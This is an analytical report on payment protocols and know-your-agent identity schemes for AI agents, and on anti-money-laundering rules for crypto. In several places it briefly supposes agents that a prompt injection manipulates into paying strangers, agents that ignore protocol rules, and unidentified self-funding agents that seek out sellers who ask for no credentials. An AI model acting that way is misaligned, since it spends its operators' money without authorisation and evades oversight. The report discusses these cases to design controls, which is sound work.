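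Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators that accounted for 99% of recorded transactions. They acted as both buyer and seller, using their own wallets, and compared each facilitator's responses with the blockchain. Each facilitator broke at least one of the study's eight security rules, and the tests found 31 vulnerabilities.

Two of the facilitators could confirm payments that hadn't properly taken place. One didn't check that the buyer had enough money, and the other accepted proof of payment that a buyer had already used. A busy facilitator could also report that a settlement had failed after the transaction had gone through. Wang and colleagues warned 14 of the 15 companies in January 2026. By 6 February, Coinbase, PayAI and Mogami had confirmed six of the vulnerabilities and fixed some of them.

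A seller's own list of paid orders can be wrong, so an investigator should compare it with the ledger. The ledger is a more reliable record of payments because the token contract moves a buyer's USDC only if the buyer's key has signed for that amount and recipient. But the ledger can't show whether the seller delivered anything. It also can't show whether the operator wanted the purchase, since an agent manipulated by a prompt injection still produces a valid signature.

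### AP2 and its mandates

x402's specification leaves budgets to the buyer's own software. An agent that holds its own key can spend everything in its wallet unless the operator has set a limit somewhere else. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, consider this kind of arrangement the main risk of agent payments. In their view, the danger isn't that an AI model makes unpredictable choices, but that it can make irreversible payments without proper controls. They recommend separating the model's decisions from authorisation and settlement, both of which should follow fixed rules.

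AP2 attempts such a separation. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. Its central idea is the mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types. A Checkout Mandate covers the purchase and goes to the merchant, while a Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, approving a specific one.

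| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Conditions on what the agent may buy | The user | The merchant |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Approval of a final order | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The merchant |
| Open Payment Mandate | Conditions on payment, such as a budget | The user | The company that supplies the payment details, and the card network if there is one |
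| Closed Payment Mandate | Approval of a payment for that order | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The same companies, and the merchant's payment processor |

(Older articles describe Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates. FARIGATE, a company whose software checks mandates, explains that these belong to version 0.1.)

When the user is present, the agent assembles an order and the merchant signs it, which commits the merchant to its terms. The user must then review and approve the final order on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary fixed code without a language model. This prevents an agent that has misunderstood the user, or that an attacker has manipulated, from misrepresenting the order when the user approves it.

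The open mandates are for users who won't be present when the purchase is made. In one of AP2's examples, a user tells an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The agent restates its interpretation of the request, and she confirms it, perhaps with a fingerprint. She then signs open mandates that contain her conditions and the agent's public key. When the tickets go on sale, the agent gets a signed order from the merchant and signs the closed mandates with its own key. The merchant can then check that the order meets her conditions and that she authorised this agent. If her conditions are too vague, the merchant can require her to come back and confirm.

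The two closed mandates contain a digital fingerprint of the same order, so nobody can attach the buyer's payment approval to a different one. This improves on x402, where the signature doesn't cover the purchase. In UCP, Google's wider protocol for shopping by agents, the Checkout Mandate must also contain the full order, signed by the merchant.

AP2 relies on the agent to obey at least one of its security rules. An agent must not present an open mandate again until it has received a rejection, which is meant to prevent it from using the same mandate for several purchases. But AP2 elsewhere assumes that the agent might be an attacker, in which case it would ignore the rule. The companies that check mandates would presumably have to keep their own records of which ones an agent has used.

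Version 0.2 covers only a single shopping agent, which is a larger gap, at least for agent economies. If that agent hires another to find the tickets, AP2 doesn't specify how the first can pass part of its authority to the second.

#### Whether a mandate identifies anyone

A mandate shows that a key was used to sign a purchase approval, but someone still has to connect that key to a person. To trust the user's approval under AP2, companies can either check a credential that belongs to the user or keep a list of agent providers they trust to have obtained the user's consent. In the second case, the evidence of consent is only as reliable as the provider's procedures.

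The user's legal name comes from the payment method. If the user buys the tickets with a credit card, the card's issuer identified her when she opened the account. The issuer can also see that an agent is involved, if the merchant or processor flags this, and can require an extra security check before approving the payment. But AP2 works with any payment method, and Google publishes a sample in which an agent pays through x402 while the user is away. If the money comes from a self-held wallet, all the mandates can be valid even though no financial firm has identified the user.

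Mandates should be most useful in disputes. If the agent buys three tickets instead of two, the mandates will show that the merchant accepted an order outside the buyer's conditions. If it buys two bad seats that still meet those conditions, the same mandates will support the merchant's case. But AP2 leaves dispute resolution to others. Klungness and colleagues also note that no court or regulator has yet tested this kind of evidence.

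### The Machine Payments Protocol

Stripe and Tempo Labs, which develops a blockchain for payments, published MPP on 18 March 2026. According to API Evangelist's *Machine Payments Protocol (MPP)*, they also submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual draft, which anyone can submit, so the IETF hasn't endorsed it.

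MPP's messages are much like x402's. According to its *Protocol overview*, the server answers a request with code 402 and a "challenge" containing the payment terms. The agent pays, repeats the request with a "credential" as proof, and gets the resource and a receipt. Stripe's *MPP* presents this as a way for sellers to charge agents without building a checkout page.

The main difference is what the agent can pay with. A single web address can accept stablecoins through Tempo, credit cards through Stripe, or bitcoin through the Lightning network, according to Cloudflare's *MPP (Machine Payments Protocol)*. According to MPP's documentation, the agent supplies a Stripe Shared Payment Token for card payments, while a payment on Tempo is an ordinary token transfer.

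Two agents could therefore buy the same data from the same server, one with a card whose issuer has identified the cardholder and the other from a wallet whose owner nobody has checked. The seller can control this by choosing which payment methods to offer. A seller that takes only cards gets buyers whose banks have identified them, but loses agents without access to a card.

A seller can also turn a buyer away after a valid payment. The IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), the June draft of the specification behind MPP, includes a reply for cases where the payment is valid but the seller's policy denies access. Sellers can use this to apply their own rules about customers, but it could also leave an agent that has paid in stablecoins waiting for a refund it can't force.

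### Card tokens for agents

ChatGPT Wallet uses a card token so that the agent never has the card number, and the card networks now offer tokens designed for agents. According to Anchorage Digital, Visa's Intelligent Commerce lets consumers set limits and conditions on the token, while Mastercard's Agent Pay ties each token to a specific agent, merchant and set of permissions. A stolen Mastercard token would therefore be of little use at another merchant.

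The money still comes from an ordinary card account, so the customer can ask the issuing bank to reverse a payment through a chargeback. In the United States, Regulation Z covers credit cards and Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts.

These protections may not cover everything an agent does. Regulation E's protections depend largely on whether the consumer authorised the transfer, and Klungness and colleagues say it is legally unsettled whether giving an agent access to an account counts as authorisation. It is also unclear what happens if the agent then ignores the consumer's instructions. Regulators haven't extended Regulation E to payments made directly in crypto, so an agent's mistake in such a payment is harder to undo.

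Card tokens also don't suit purchases that cost less than the card fee. Mastercard launched a separate product, Agent Pay for Machines, in June 2026, with Anchorage as one of its partners.

### Where the identity check survives

| Payment method | Who has identified the payer | Who can refuse | Whether the payer can reverse it | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402 in a stablecoin | Nobody, unless the wallet's provider has | The seller, its facilitator if it uses one, the token's issuer, and a custodial wallet's provider | No, but the seller can send a refund | Two addresses and an amount on a public ledger, plus the seller's own logs |
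| AP2 | The card issuer, or nobody if the money comes from a self-held wallet | The user, the merchant, and the companies that check mandates or handle the payment | By chargeback if the payment is on a card | Signed mandates and receipts, plus the records of the payment method |
| MPP | The card issuer, or nobody if the money comes from a self-held wallet | The seller, and whoever runs the payment method | By chargeback if the payment is on a card | A receipt, plus the records of the payment method |
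| Card token | The card issuer | The issuer, the card network and the merchant | Usually, by chargeback | Card records under the cardholder's name |

Every card token is tied to a card account, so it relies on the bank's identity check of the account holder. That check still has the same weaknesses, so a hired accomplice with a genuine card could still give an agent access to it.

x402 allows payment without an identity check. The operator may have passed one at an exchange, but nothing in the payment depends on it. AP2 and MPP carry a check forward only if the payment method already includes one. AP2 adds good evidence of what the user approved, which is valuable to an honest user, but an unidentified operator can sign a mandate too.

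Cards are therefore the only one of the four that excludes an agent with no identified person behind it. Such an agent will look for sellers that take stablecoins, and x402 and MPP both make stablecoins easier for sellers to accept.

Anchorage also argues that payment protocols don't replace banks. It accepts that spending caps and signed mandates may be enough for a $30 card purchase, but a bank already stands behind that purchase. Most agent payments today are small stablecoin transfers with no issuing bank and no chargeback. "The controls improve fastest where the recourse problem is smallest", it concludes. Anchorage has an interest in this argument, but the table supports it.

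A single x402 payment is usually too small to be worth disputing. Fireblocks includes a refund function in its software for sellers, which will be enough when the seller is honest. It would be little help to a company whose agent had made 100,000 bad purchases at 30 cents each.

### How much agents pay through these protocols

Anchorage reports that agents moved more than $73 million in roughly 176 million blockchain payments over a year. It also gives an average payment of about 31 cents, which it attributes to Keyrock. These figures are inconsistent, because $73 million divided by 176 million payments is about 41 cents per payment.

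Other counts support the lower average. Spark cites Coinbase figures from April 2026 of 165 million x402 payments worth roughly $50 million, or 30 cents each. The 15 facilitators that Wang and colleagues list handled about 157 million payments worth $41 million, or 26 cents each, the same as in Hodge's larger count. The $73 million may cover a different period or payments outside x402, but Anchorage doesn't explain the difference, so the figure isn't a sound basis for an average.

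The figure of 30 cents gives a poor idea of a typical payment because averages vary widely between facilitators. Coinbase's average is about 90 times Heurist's, and a small facilitator called Mogami averaged $17 on fewer than 18,000 payments. Network fees are low enough for very small purchases. Wang and colleagues found that facilitators had spent about $202,000 on fees for nearly 120 million payments, or roughly 0.17 cents each, though that is still close to half the value of an average payment through Heurist.

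Public trackers also differ on the number of payments. Wang and colleagues used x402scan data showing more than 150 million, while the tracker that Ling, Chen and colleagues cite had counted only about 130 million by May 2026. Trackers identify x402 payments by the addresses of known facilitators, so they can miss sellers that settle their own payments. Activity appears to have fallen. Wang and colleagues found a peak of about 3.5 million payments a day in late 2025, and Ling, Chen and colleagues report that monthly numbers had declined by the following spring.

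None of these studies measured how much of the traffic is testing. The closest estimates come from Hodge and *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, which both discounted a large share of x402 activity as self-payments and similar flows. That share could include developers testing their own services and people inflating their numbers.

Wang and colleagues found further signs of automated activity. On Base, the blockchain with the most payments in their data, 57 senders accounted for over half of the failed payments, mostly by submitting authorisations that were no longer usable. This could be deliberate abuse or badly written software that keeps retrying. On Solana, facilitators had been paying a small deposit to open token accounts for other people, and about 61% of those accounts closed after fewer than three transfers. Real customers would probably have kept them longer.

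Automated traffic can be genuine, since real agents are automated too. Spark repeats a Coinbase figure of 69,000 active AI agents, but a blockchain shows only addresses, so this is presumably a count of wallets that behave like agents. Hodge's two tests for agent activity are a better but still rough guide.

It is also unclear what the money buys. Range reports that most x402 volume goes to a few large providers of search, data and web infrastructure, which would be reassuring because such companies are easy to find and have their own bank accounts. But *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* could trace very little of the money in its sample to a named service. Range may know of sellers not identified in the study, or it may be describing its own customers' agents.

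AP2 and card tokens have no public ledger from which outsiders could make similar estimates. The blockchain may also become less informative about x402. Coinbase now offers batch settlement, in which an agent signs a series of vouchers and the seller claims them together, so one blockchain transaction can cover thousands of payments. This makes small purchases much cheaper, but the public record will show only a total, and anyone who wants details of individual payments will have to ask the seller or the facilitator.

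## Know-your-agent schemes and what they verify

A seller that takes x402 payments can ask an agent for credentials, but x402 doesn't specify what those credentials should prove. Know-your-agent (KYA) schemes try to, by verifying which agent is acting, for whom and within what limits. If enough sellers required these credentials, an agent with no identified operator would struggle to spend its tokens, even though no bank takes part in the payment.

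*Agent-to-Agent Finance* divides KYA into five checks. Suppose a law firm lets an agent buy court records for up to $200 a month.

| Check | Question | Answer for the law firm's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent is this, who operates it, and which legal person stands behind it? | An agent with a permanent identifier, operated by the firm |
| Capability | What can it technically do? | Search databases and sign payments from the firm's wallet |
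| Authority | What may it do? | Buy court records from approved sellers, up to $200 a month |
| Provenance | What led to this action? | A lawyer's request, the model and tools the agent used, and the seller's receipt |
| Recourse | Who can stop, dispute or put right what it does? | The office manager, who can cut off its access to the wallet |

The paper distinguishes an agent's capability from its authority. If the firm's wallet holds $5,000, the agent may be able to send all of it to a stranger even though nobody has authorized it to.

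Only the identity check in a know-your-agent scheme resembles what a bank does when someone opens an account. A scheme can give an agent a permanent identifier without finding out who operates it, which completes only half of that check. The firm also has to repeat the checks, because it can change the agent's model or tools without changing its identifier.

### A KYAPay token from issue to expiry

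KYAPay is a credential format from Skyfire, which runs a marketplace where agents buy and sell services. Agarwal and Jones (2026), in *KYAPay Token*, describe it in a draft submitted to the IETF, with the same unendorsed status as the MPP draft. The "token" here is a small signed file, not a crypto token. It can carry identity details, payment details or both. The law firm's agent would use one like this:

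1. An issuer such as Skyfire verifies the law firm, much as a bank verifies a business customer. It also verifies the agent and the company whose platform the agent runs on.
2. The agent requests a token for one seller, a court records database.
3. The issuer creates a token that identifies the firm, the platform and the agent, names the seller's web domain, and gives the times of issue and expiry. It signs the token with its private key.
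4. The agent sends the token to the seller with its request.
5. The seller confirms that it trusts the issuer, then checks the signature, the times and the domain.
6. When the token expires, the agent has to get a new one.

In step 5, the seller must use a list of trusted issuers that it drew up beforehand. Otherwise an operator could invent an issuer and vouch for itself.

By default, the token identifies the law firm by a code instead of its name. Each seller sees a different code, so sellers can't tell from the codes that they share a customer. The issuer may add a name, email address or phone number only if the seller needs it for the transaction and the firm has agreed.

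KYAPay doesn't allow anonymous payments. The issuer must verify a buyer before creating a payment token, whether the buyer pays by card or in USDC. A USDC payment made through KYAPay has an identified person or company behind it, which an ordinary x402 payment may lack.

The issuer must also keep records that connect each token to the identity check behind it. An investigator who obtained a token from the seller could therefore ask its issuer who the buyer was, without tracing any wallets. Agarwal and Jones let national law decide how long issuers keep these records and when they hand them over.

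The token specification has no procedure for cancelling a token early. If the law firm finds that an attacker controls its agent, it can ask the issuer to stop creating new tokens, but the last one remains valid until it expires. Tokens in the draft's example last five minutes. Sellers also allow for differences between clocks, and with the recommended tolerance of 30 seconds, a stolen token could be usable for six minutes in total.

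A token that expires after six minutes rarely needs to be revoked. But the draft sets no maximum lifetime. It only tells issuers to choose the shortest one that suits the transaction, so an issuer could create tokens that last much longer to save its customers trouble.

### Visa's list of approved agents

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol addresses a more basic problem, how online shops can tell a customer's agent from a hostile bot. Shops have traditionally relied on a program's self-reported name and its internet address, but Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* points out that a program can fake both.

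Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs each request with a private key. The shop checks the signature with the matching public key, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* adds that shops check signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents. The agent also tells the shop whether it is browsing or buying and whether its user already has an account there, and it can include payment details.

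A valid signature shows that the request came from an agent on Visa's list and that nobody has altered the request since. How far a shop can rely on this depends on how carefully Visa approves agents. The signature alone doesn't give the shop the user's legal name, which comes from the card or the shop account.

### Mastercard's record of what the user wanted

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, focuses on authority instead. It is compatible with AP2 and its mandates. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) says Verifiable Intent links the cardholder, their instructions and the resulting purchase in a single record.

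Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) explains how a user can authorize an agent to make a purchase, using the example of a user who wants a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse. A credential provider first gives the user a signed credential, valid for about a year, which contains their email address and the last four digits of their card. It also names a key on the user's device. The user signs the shopping conditions with that key and names the agent's key, which gives the agent authority for between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent then signs the order and the payment with its own key, and these signatures are valid for about five minutes.

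Each credential specifies the key that must sign the next one, so anyone checking the purchase can trace it back to the cardholder. The agent sends the order to the shop and the payment details to the card network, so each sees only what it needs.

Software can check the amount and the shop automatically, but Mastercard treats descriptions such as brand, colour and size as background information. The checks should catch an agent that spends $350 but could miss one that spends $280 on a child's racket.

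The 30-day limit is also much longer than the life of a KYAPay token. Someone who steals the agent's key on the first day could keep buying within the user's conditions for a month, unless someone notices the theft and withdraws the agent's authority.

### Ethereum's registry and its reviews

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for listing agents on the Ethereum blockchain and others like it. An operator registers an agent by sending a transaction to a smart contract, which assigns the agent a number. The number leads to a file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses where others can reach it. Registration doesn't require the operator's legal name, so an agent that controls a wallet could register itself.

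Customers can score an agent from 0 to 100, and outside validators can record whether they checked its work. This could help a seller check whether an agent has behaved well before. But anyone can create wallets and post reviews from them. If ten real customers give an agent an average of 40 and its operator adds 90 fake scores of 100, the average rises to 94. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* acknowledges this problem and suggests counting only reviewers that the reader trusts, so somebody has to work out which reviewers are real.

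An agent's owner can also transfer its identifier to somebody else, as they could a digital collectible. A fraudster could buy an identifier with years of genuine good reviews and attach it to a different agent from the one reviewed.

So far the registry contains little that could build trust. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites one study that found many registrations were placeholders instead of working agents, and another that found useful evidence for only a small subset of agents.

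| Scheme | Who vouches for the agent | Is there a verified person or company behind it? | What limits can it carry? | How does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KYAPay | The token's issuer | Yes, though the seller may see only a code | One seller and, for payments, an amount | The token expires, after five minutes in the draft's example |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Visa has approved the agent, and the user's identity comes from a card or shop account | Whether the agent is browsing or buying | Visa can presumably remove the agent from its registry |
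| Verifiable Intent | The cardholder | Yes, the cardholder, if the card's issuer has identified them | Amount, shop and items | The agent's authority expires within 30 days |
| ERC-8004 | Nobody, though customers can review it | No | None | The owner can transfer the identifier, but earlier entries stay on the blockchain |

KYAPay is the only one of these schemes that requires an identity check for every credential. Verifiable Intent relies on a check that the cardholder has normally already passed. ERC-8004 records a persistent identifier and a reputation, which may help a seller avoid a bad agent, but it doesn't identify anyone the seller could sue if cheated.

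### The IMF note's three layers

Davidovic and Tourpe divide an agent's payment into three layers to show where these checks could fit. In the first, the agent interprets what its user wants, compares the options and proposes a payment. In the second, ordinary software applies fixed rules to the proposal, including checks on the agent's identity, its mandate, its budget and sanctions. In the third, a payment system moves the money without reassessing the proposal. A proposal that fails in the second layer is returned to the agent or rejected.

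Suppose a prompt injection makes the law firm's agent try to send $5,000 to a stranger. The agent has failed in the first layer, but the second can still reject the payment because it exceeds the $200 limit and the recipient isn't an approved seller. Verifying the agent's identity would not stop this payment without the limits attached to that identity.

Davidovic and Tourpe present the layers as a design to aim for, not a description of existing systems. An agent that holds its own key and pays through x402 can skip most of the second layer.

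They also want a person to approve large or risky payments, and "kill switches" that can stop an agent before a payment becomes irreversible. They prefer to spread control across several parts of the payment system, because a single central switch would attract attackers, who could use it to stop honest payments. Waiting for human approval, however, can leave a company short of cash at the wrong moment, and people may not cope when many agents fail at once.

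The IMF note says regulators should "consider the implications" of moving from know-your-customer (KYC) to know-your-agent (KYA) checks, with verifiable identities that link financial bots to legal entities. It does not recommend the move, and it gives its authors' views, not necessarily the IMF's.

### Singapore and recognition between networks

A shop that accepts only Mastercard's credentials may not recognise an agent that Visa has approved. Gordon reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced on 6 September 2026 that they had begun work on a shared framework to let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise one another's trusted agents. They are working through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform that Singapore's central bank convened.

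Shared recognition would save honest operators from registering the same agent many times. But a fraudulent agent that got past the most careless participant could also use its approval everywhere, so the participants will need to agree on minimum checks as well as message formats.

Singapore has also published a model governance framework for organisations that deploy agents. As Davidovic and Tourpe describe it, organisations should assess risks beforehand, limit what agents can do and which tools and data they can access, and decide where a person must give approval. The framework is guidance for organisations that want to act responsibly, and it does little about operators who are trying to stay hidden.

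### Sellers who don't ask

A credential keeps agents out only if sellers refuse those without one. Skyfire's *Identity Verification (KYA)* says that sellers "can require" verified identity, so each seller decides whether to do so. Skyfire's *Know Your Agent (KYA)* says that if a buyer hasn't reached the level of verification a seller requires, the token isn't created and the transaction stops.

Suppose 100 companies rent out processors and 95 require a credential. An unidentified agent can still rent from the other five, perhaps at a higher price, and those five gain business by not requiring one. Tomašev and colleagues describe this collective action problem for permeability. The law solves it for banks by requiring them all to identify their customers, while KYA is so far mostly a commercial choice.

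Sellers have their own reasons to ask for credentials. A shop that accepts cards loses money when a cardholder disputes an agent's purchase, and a credential may help it win the dispute. Agarwal and Jones also argue that detailed credentials let a website block one malicious user instead of blocking everyone on the same agent platform.

Sellers have the least reason to demand credentials in the part of the agent economy that most needs a barrier. A company that sells data for a few cents in USDC faces no chargebacks, so demanding credentials would lose it some sales and bring little in return. Sellers have more reason to ask for credentials on card purchases, but those already exclude agents with no identified person behind them.

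Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* reports that the protocol's first version applies only to Visa's own network, and that Visa is working with Coinbase to make it compatible with x402. Compatibility could make it easier for sellers who accept stablecoins to ask agents for credentials, but it wouldn't require them to.

Website security companies may have more influence than individual sellers over whether agents need credentials. They already decide which automated visitors to block for many websites, and *Using KYAPay Tokens* (Agarwal, Jones and Thumma, 2026) describes how they could check the tokens. If a few of the largest companies started blocking agents without credentials by default, most sellers would probably keep that setting, which could make KYA nearly compulsory on much of the web without any new law. The requirement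 still wouldn't apply to agents that deal with each other directly, without using those companies.

For a self-funding agent, the sellers that matter most are hosting companies, since it can't run without one.

### Copied tokens and hired agents

Anyone who copies an ordinary KYAPay token can use it until it expires, though only at the seller it names. The issuer can prevent this by tying the token to a key that the agent holds and must use to sign each request. A thief who has only the token can't produce the signature, but this protection works only if the seller checks for it.

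Agarwal and Jones warn that a token can also leak into a language model's context or a stored transcript if the agent receives it through a tool that passes results back to the model. The tokens aren't encrypted, so anyone who reads the transcript can read the identity details.

An agent can also share its credentials deliberately. Suppose the law firm's agent hires a second agent to search foreign archives and gives it a copy of an ordinary token. The second agent's requests will appear to come from a verified law firm, although it belongs to somebody the firm has never heard of. If it misuses the access, the misuse will be recorded under the firm's name.

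A better scheme would give the second agent its own credential, with narrower permissions and a link to the first. IETF's *AIP* (2026), another individual draft, applies this approach to revocation, so that revoking an agent also revokes the agents below it within a set time. This limits how long an attacker can use a hijacked agent, but the draft leaves preventing the hijack to the agent's developer.

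Hired accomplices who can get past a bank's identity check can also get past a know-your-agent (KYA) check. Skyfire verifies an owner once and applies the result to all of that owner's agents, so an accomplice with a genuine passport could pass the check and then let a stranger run a thousand agents under that verification.

A seller that discovered the fraud could try to block the accomplice, because KYAPay gives it the same code for all of a person's agents on one platform. If the accomplice returned through a different platform, though, the seller would see a new code. Agarwal and Jones chose this design to make people harder to track, but it also means a seller would need the issuer's help to enforce a ban.

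A verified agent can misbehave even if its operator is honest. A prompt injection can change what the agent does without invalidating its credential or payment signature. Similarly, by Ethereum's own account, ERC-8004 can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. A verified identity gives a victim someone to hold responsible afterwards, but this helps only if that person has money and lives somewhere a court can reach.

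### Incode's missing human

Incode's *What the IMF Got Right About Know Your Agent* argues that the standards in the IMF note verify the agent and its mandate but not the person behind them. Its example is an agent that submits a $50,000 insurance claim for a policyholder. The agent may be on a registry and the mandate may have a valid signature, but the insurer doesn't know whether the policyholder is alive, is acting freely, or is the person who signed.

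Incode sells identity checks and ends by inviting readers to buy them. But it sensibly doesn't ask for a new check when an agent spends $4 at a vending machine or reorders printer toner within a monthly cap. It sees a gap when an agent tries something its user wouldn't have specifically authorised when setting it up.

One answer is for the second layer to reject such an action. If the policyholder's mandate covers claims up to $1,000, the $50,000 claim fails and the agent has to ask for a new mandate, which is a natural time to check the person again. Incode's objection then applies mainly to mandates broad enough to allow actions the user never considered, and to identity thieves who signed the mandate themselves.

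Davidovic and Tourpe call for ways to verify both the agent's identity and the authority the user has delegated to it, and for human approval of large payments. Incode is right that these measures would not confirm who gives the approval.

KYAPay comes closer to doing so. Its tokens can record how the issuer verified the person's identity, and how and when the person last logged in or confirmed an action. An insurer could refuse a large claim unless the policyholder had confirmed it with a face scan in the past ten minutes. Fourez says merchants using Verifiable Intent can decide whether an autonomous purchase needs further confirmation. Both schemes leave the decision to the seller, so the opt-in problem remains, though it is smaller.

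Other identity companies want to check people continuously. Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity* quotes several of them, including an executive at Regula who said that authentication "can no longer rely on a single login". These companies would all gain from selling more checks. Confirming every payment would also defeat the purpose of an agent. If an agent made 1,000 payments a day and each confirmation by camera took five seconds, its user would spend about 83 minutes a day confirming payments.

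Confirming only large payments is more practical than confirming every payment, as long as the limit applies to the total amount paid. Otherwise an attacker could split $50,000 into a thousand payments of $50.

None of these checks would catch a willing accomplice, because the accomplice is a live person, is the one who signed, and will look into the camera whenever the stranger running the agents asks.

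### Privacy, exclusion and the card networks

KYAPay protects customers' privacy from sellers better than from the issuer. The issuer records which person's agent requested a token for which seller and when, so its files could show much of what a person's agents do online. Coin Center's warning about databases that link identities to payment histories applies to these files too.

The codes that differ between sellers also help less if an agent pays in stablecoins. A seller that knows the law firm's name can look up the wallet's other payments, unless the firm uses separate wallets for different sellers and funds them without revealing the connection.

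KYA could also extend identity checks to more activities. A person who can't pass one may be unable to open a bank account, but can still read most websites. Agarwal and Jones want tokens to help agents visit websites and create accounts as well as pay. If websites came to require tokens for all of this, the same person might be unable to use an agent even to compare bus timetables. The draft advises sellers not to demand names for activities such as browsing a catalogue, but even a token without a name requires a verified person behind it.

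Shops may treat an independent developer's agent as a hostile bot until Visa or another recognised company approves it. Large agent platforms can handle the paperwork more easily, so strict credential requirements would tend to favour them.

The card networks stand to gain influence over which agents can shop. Visa keeps the list of approved agents and earns money when they pay by card. It can remove agents to fight fraud, but an operator removed by mistake could lose access to every shop that relies on the list. Shared recognition between Visa, Mastercard and Ant could reduce this risk by giving operators a choice of where to apply, or increase it if all three honored a refusal by any one of them.

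Mastercard has less direct control over Verifiable Intent because it published the specification under an open licence and other companies can use it without joining a Mastercard registry. But Mastercard still maintains the specification, and PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* questions whether one company's framework can become the industry standard.

KYAPay allows many issuers and lets each seller choose which to trust. But a small seller has little time to investigate issuers and will probably accept the few that everyone else accepts. An operator refused by those few would then have much the same choice as one refused by Visa. It could look for sellers that don't ask for a credential, or forgo the purchase.

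## What anti-money-laundering rules have achieved against crypto

Sellers can usually choose whether to ask an agent for credentials, but many countries have for years legally required crypto exchanges to identify their customers. How well those checks have worked against human criminals is the best available guide to what compulsory checks could do about agents.

### Rules for companies instead of the network

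Regulators can't license a blockchain like Bitcoin, which has no head office and runs on computers owned by strangers in many countries. FATF therefore aimed its rules at the companies people use to buy, sell and store crypto. In October 2018 it extended Recommendation 15, which covers new technologies, to these companies, and in June 2019 it adopted the details.

Under Recommendation 15, a country must assess the risks that crypto poses, license or register its crypto service providers, supervise them, and punish anyone who operates without a licence. The providers have much the same AML duties as banks. A country may also ban crypto businesses. FATF can't impose any of this, since only national law binds a company, but it publishes ratings of each country and keeps lists of those with weak controls.

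The best-known duty is the Travel Rule, which requires details of the sender and recipient to accompany a transfer. Suppose a consultant sends 5,000 USDC from her account at one exchange to a freelancer's account at another. The blockchain identifies them only by wallet addresses, so her exchange must separately send the other exchange both people's names and account numbers, plus another detail about her, such as her street address. Police can then ask either exchange who paid whom.

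Banks have long attached such details to wire transfers. Crypto companies have to send the details through a separate channel, so the rule works only if the two companies can exchange them and both companies' countries require it.

Most agent payments are too small for the full travel rule. FATF lets countries require less information on transfers below 1,000 dollars or euros, and the American rule starts at $3,000, about 10,000 times the size of an average x402 payment. But the European Union has no minimum for transfers between crypto companies.

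Transfers between self-held wallets fall outside the rule whatever their size. No company takes part in them, so nobody has to report suspicious ones. In its seventh update on how countries apply its crypto standards, FATF (2026) calls this a "structural gap". Of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of such transfers, 58 rated it high. But only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collect figures on them, and FATF gave up on publishing its own figures because data companies' numbers differed too much.

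### What countries have put into practice

By April 2026, assessors had rated 149 jurisdictions on Recommendation 15. Only the Bahamas complied fully, and another 51 largely complied. The other 97, or 65%, were partially compliant or not compliant at all, a small improvement from 70% in 2025.

Countries describe their own progress more favourably than the assessors do:

| Requirement | Countries that told FATF they had done it | Countries that assessors rated as meeting or mostly meeting it |
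|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of crypto | 124 of 145 (86%) | 48 of 149 (32%) |
| Require licences or registration | 95 of 130 (73%) | 59 of 149 (40%) |
| Apply the Travel Rule | 91 of 109 have passed a law (83%) | 43 of 149 (29%), for all customer checks and similar duties, including the Travel Rule |

The two columns cover different groups of countries, and some ratings are old, with the American one dating from 2020. Assessors also look for more than a law or a finished document, so a risk assessment that nobody uses to plan inspections earns a poor rating. But the survey answers have problems too, since some countries reported that they had inspected a crypto company but never licensed one.

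Of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's global network, 91 have a Travel Rule law, and only 36 of those have so far taken any supervisory or enforcement action focused on it.

Coverage is better for most customers than a count of countries suggests, because a few large markets handle most of the trade. FATF lists the members and other jurisdictions that account for about 97% of the global crypto market, and most of them have either passed a Travel Rule law or banned crypto businesses. Argentina, Cambodia, Colombia and Vietnam are among the exceptions. An honest customer will therefore usually face an identity check, but a launderer can avoid one by finding a single exchange that doesn't require it.

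### Exchanges that serve customers from abroad

Many of those exchanges are offshore, meaning they serve customers in countries where they aren't based. FATF's standard requires a company to have a licence in the country where it was created, but lets other countries decide whether to license companies that serve their residents from abroad. According to FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Off-shore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026), 37 of the 80 jurisdictions with licensing rules licensed such companies in 2025. The 2026 survey, which used a larger group, found at least 39 of 114 that did.

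It can be very hard for investigators to get information from offshore companies. When Spanish investigators asked exchanges based in Spain about certain customers, they were told that a foreign branch of the same group served those customers. The branch turned out to be an independent data-processing company with no crypto licence, and it disputed the investigators' right to ask. French authorities have received similar answers.

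Some offshore exchanges pose as an ordinary individual to open an account at a licensed exchange, then use it to serve their own customers. The licensed exchange may then be handling money for thousands of people after checking the identity of only one. Know-your-agent checks have the same weakness, because one accomplice can pass the check and then run a thousand agents.

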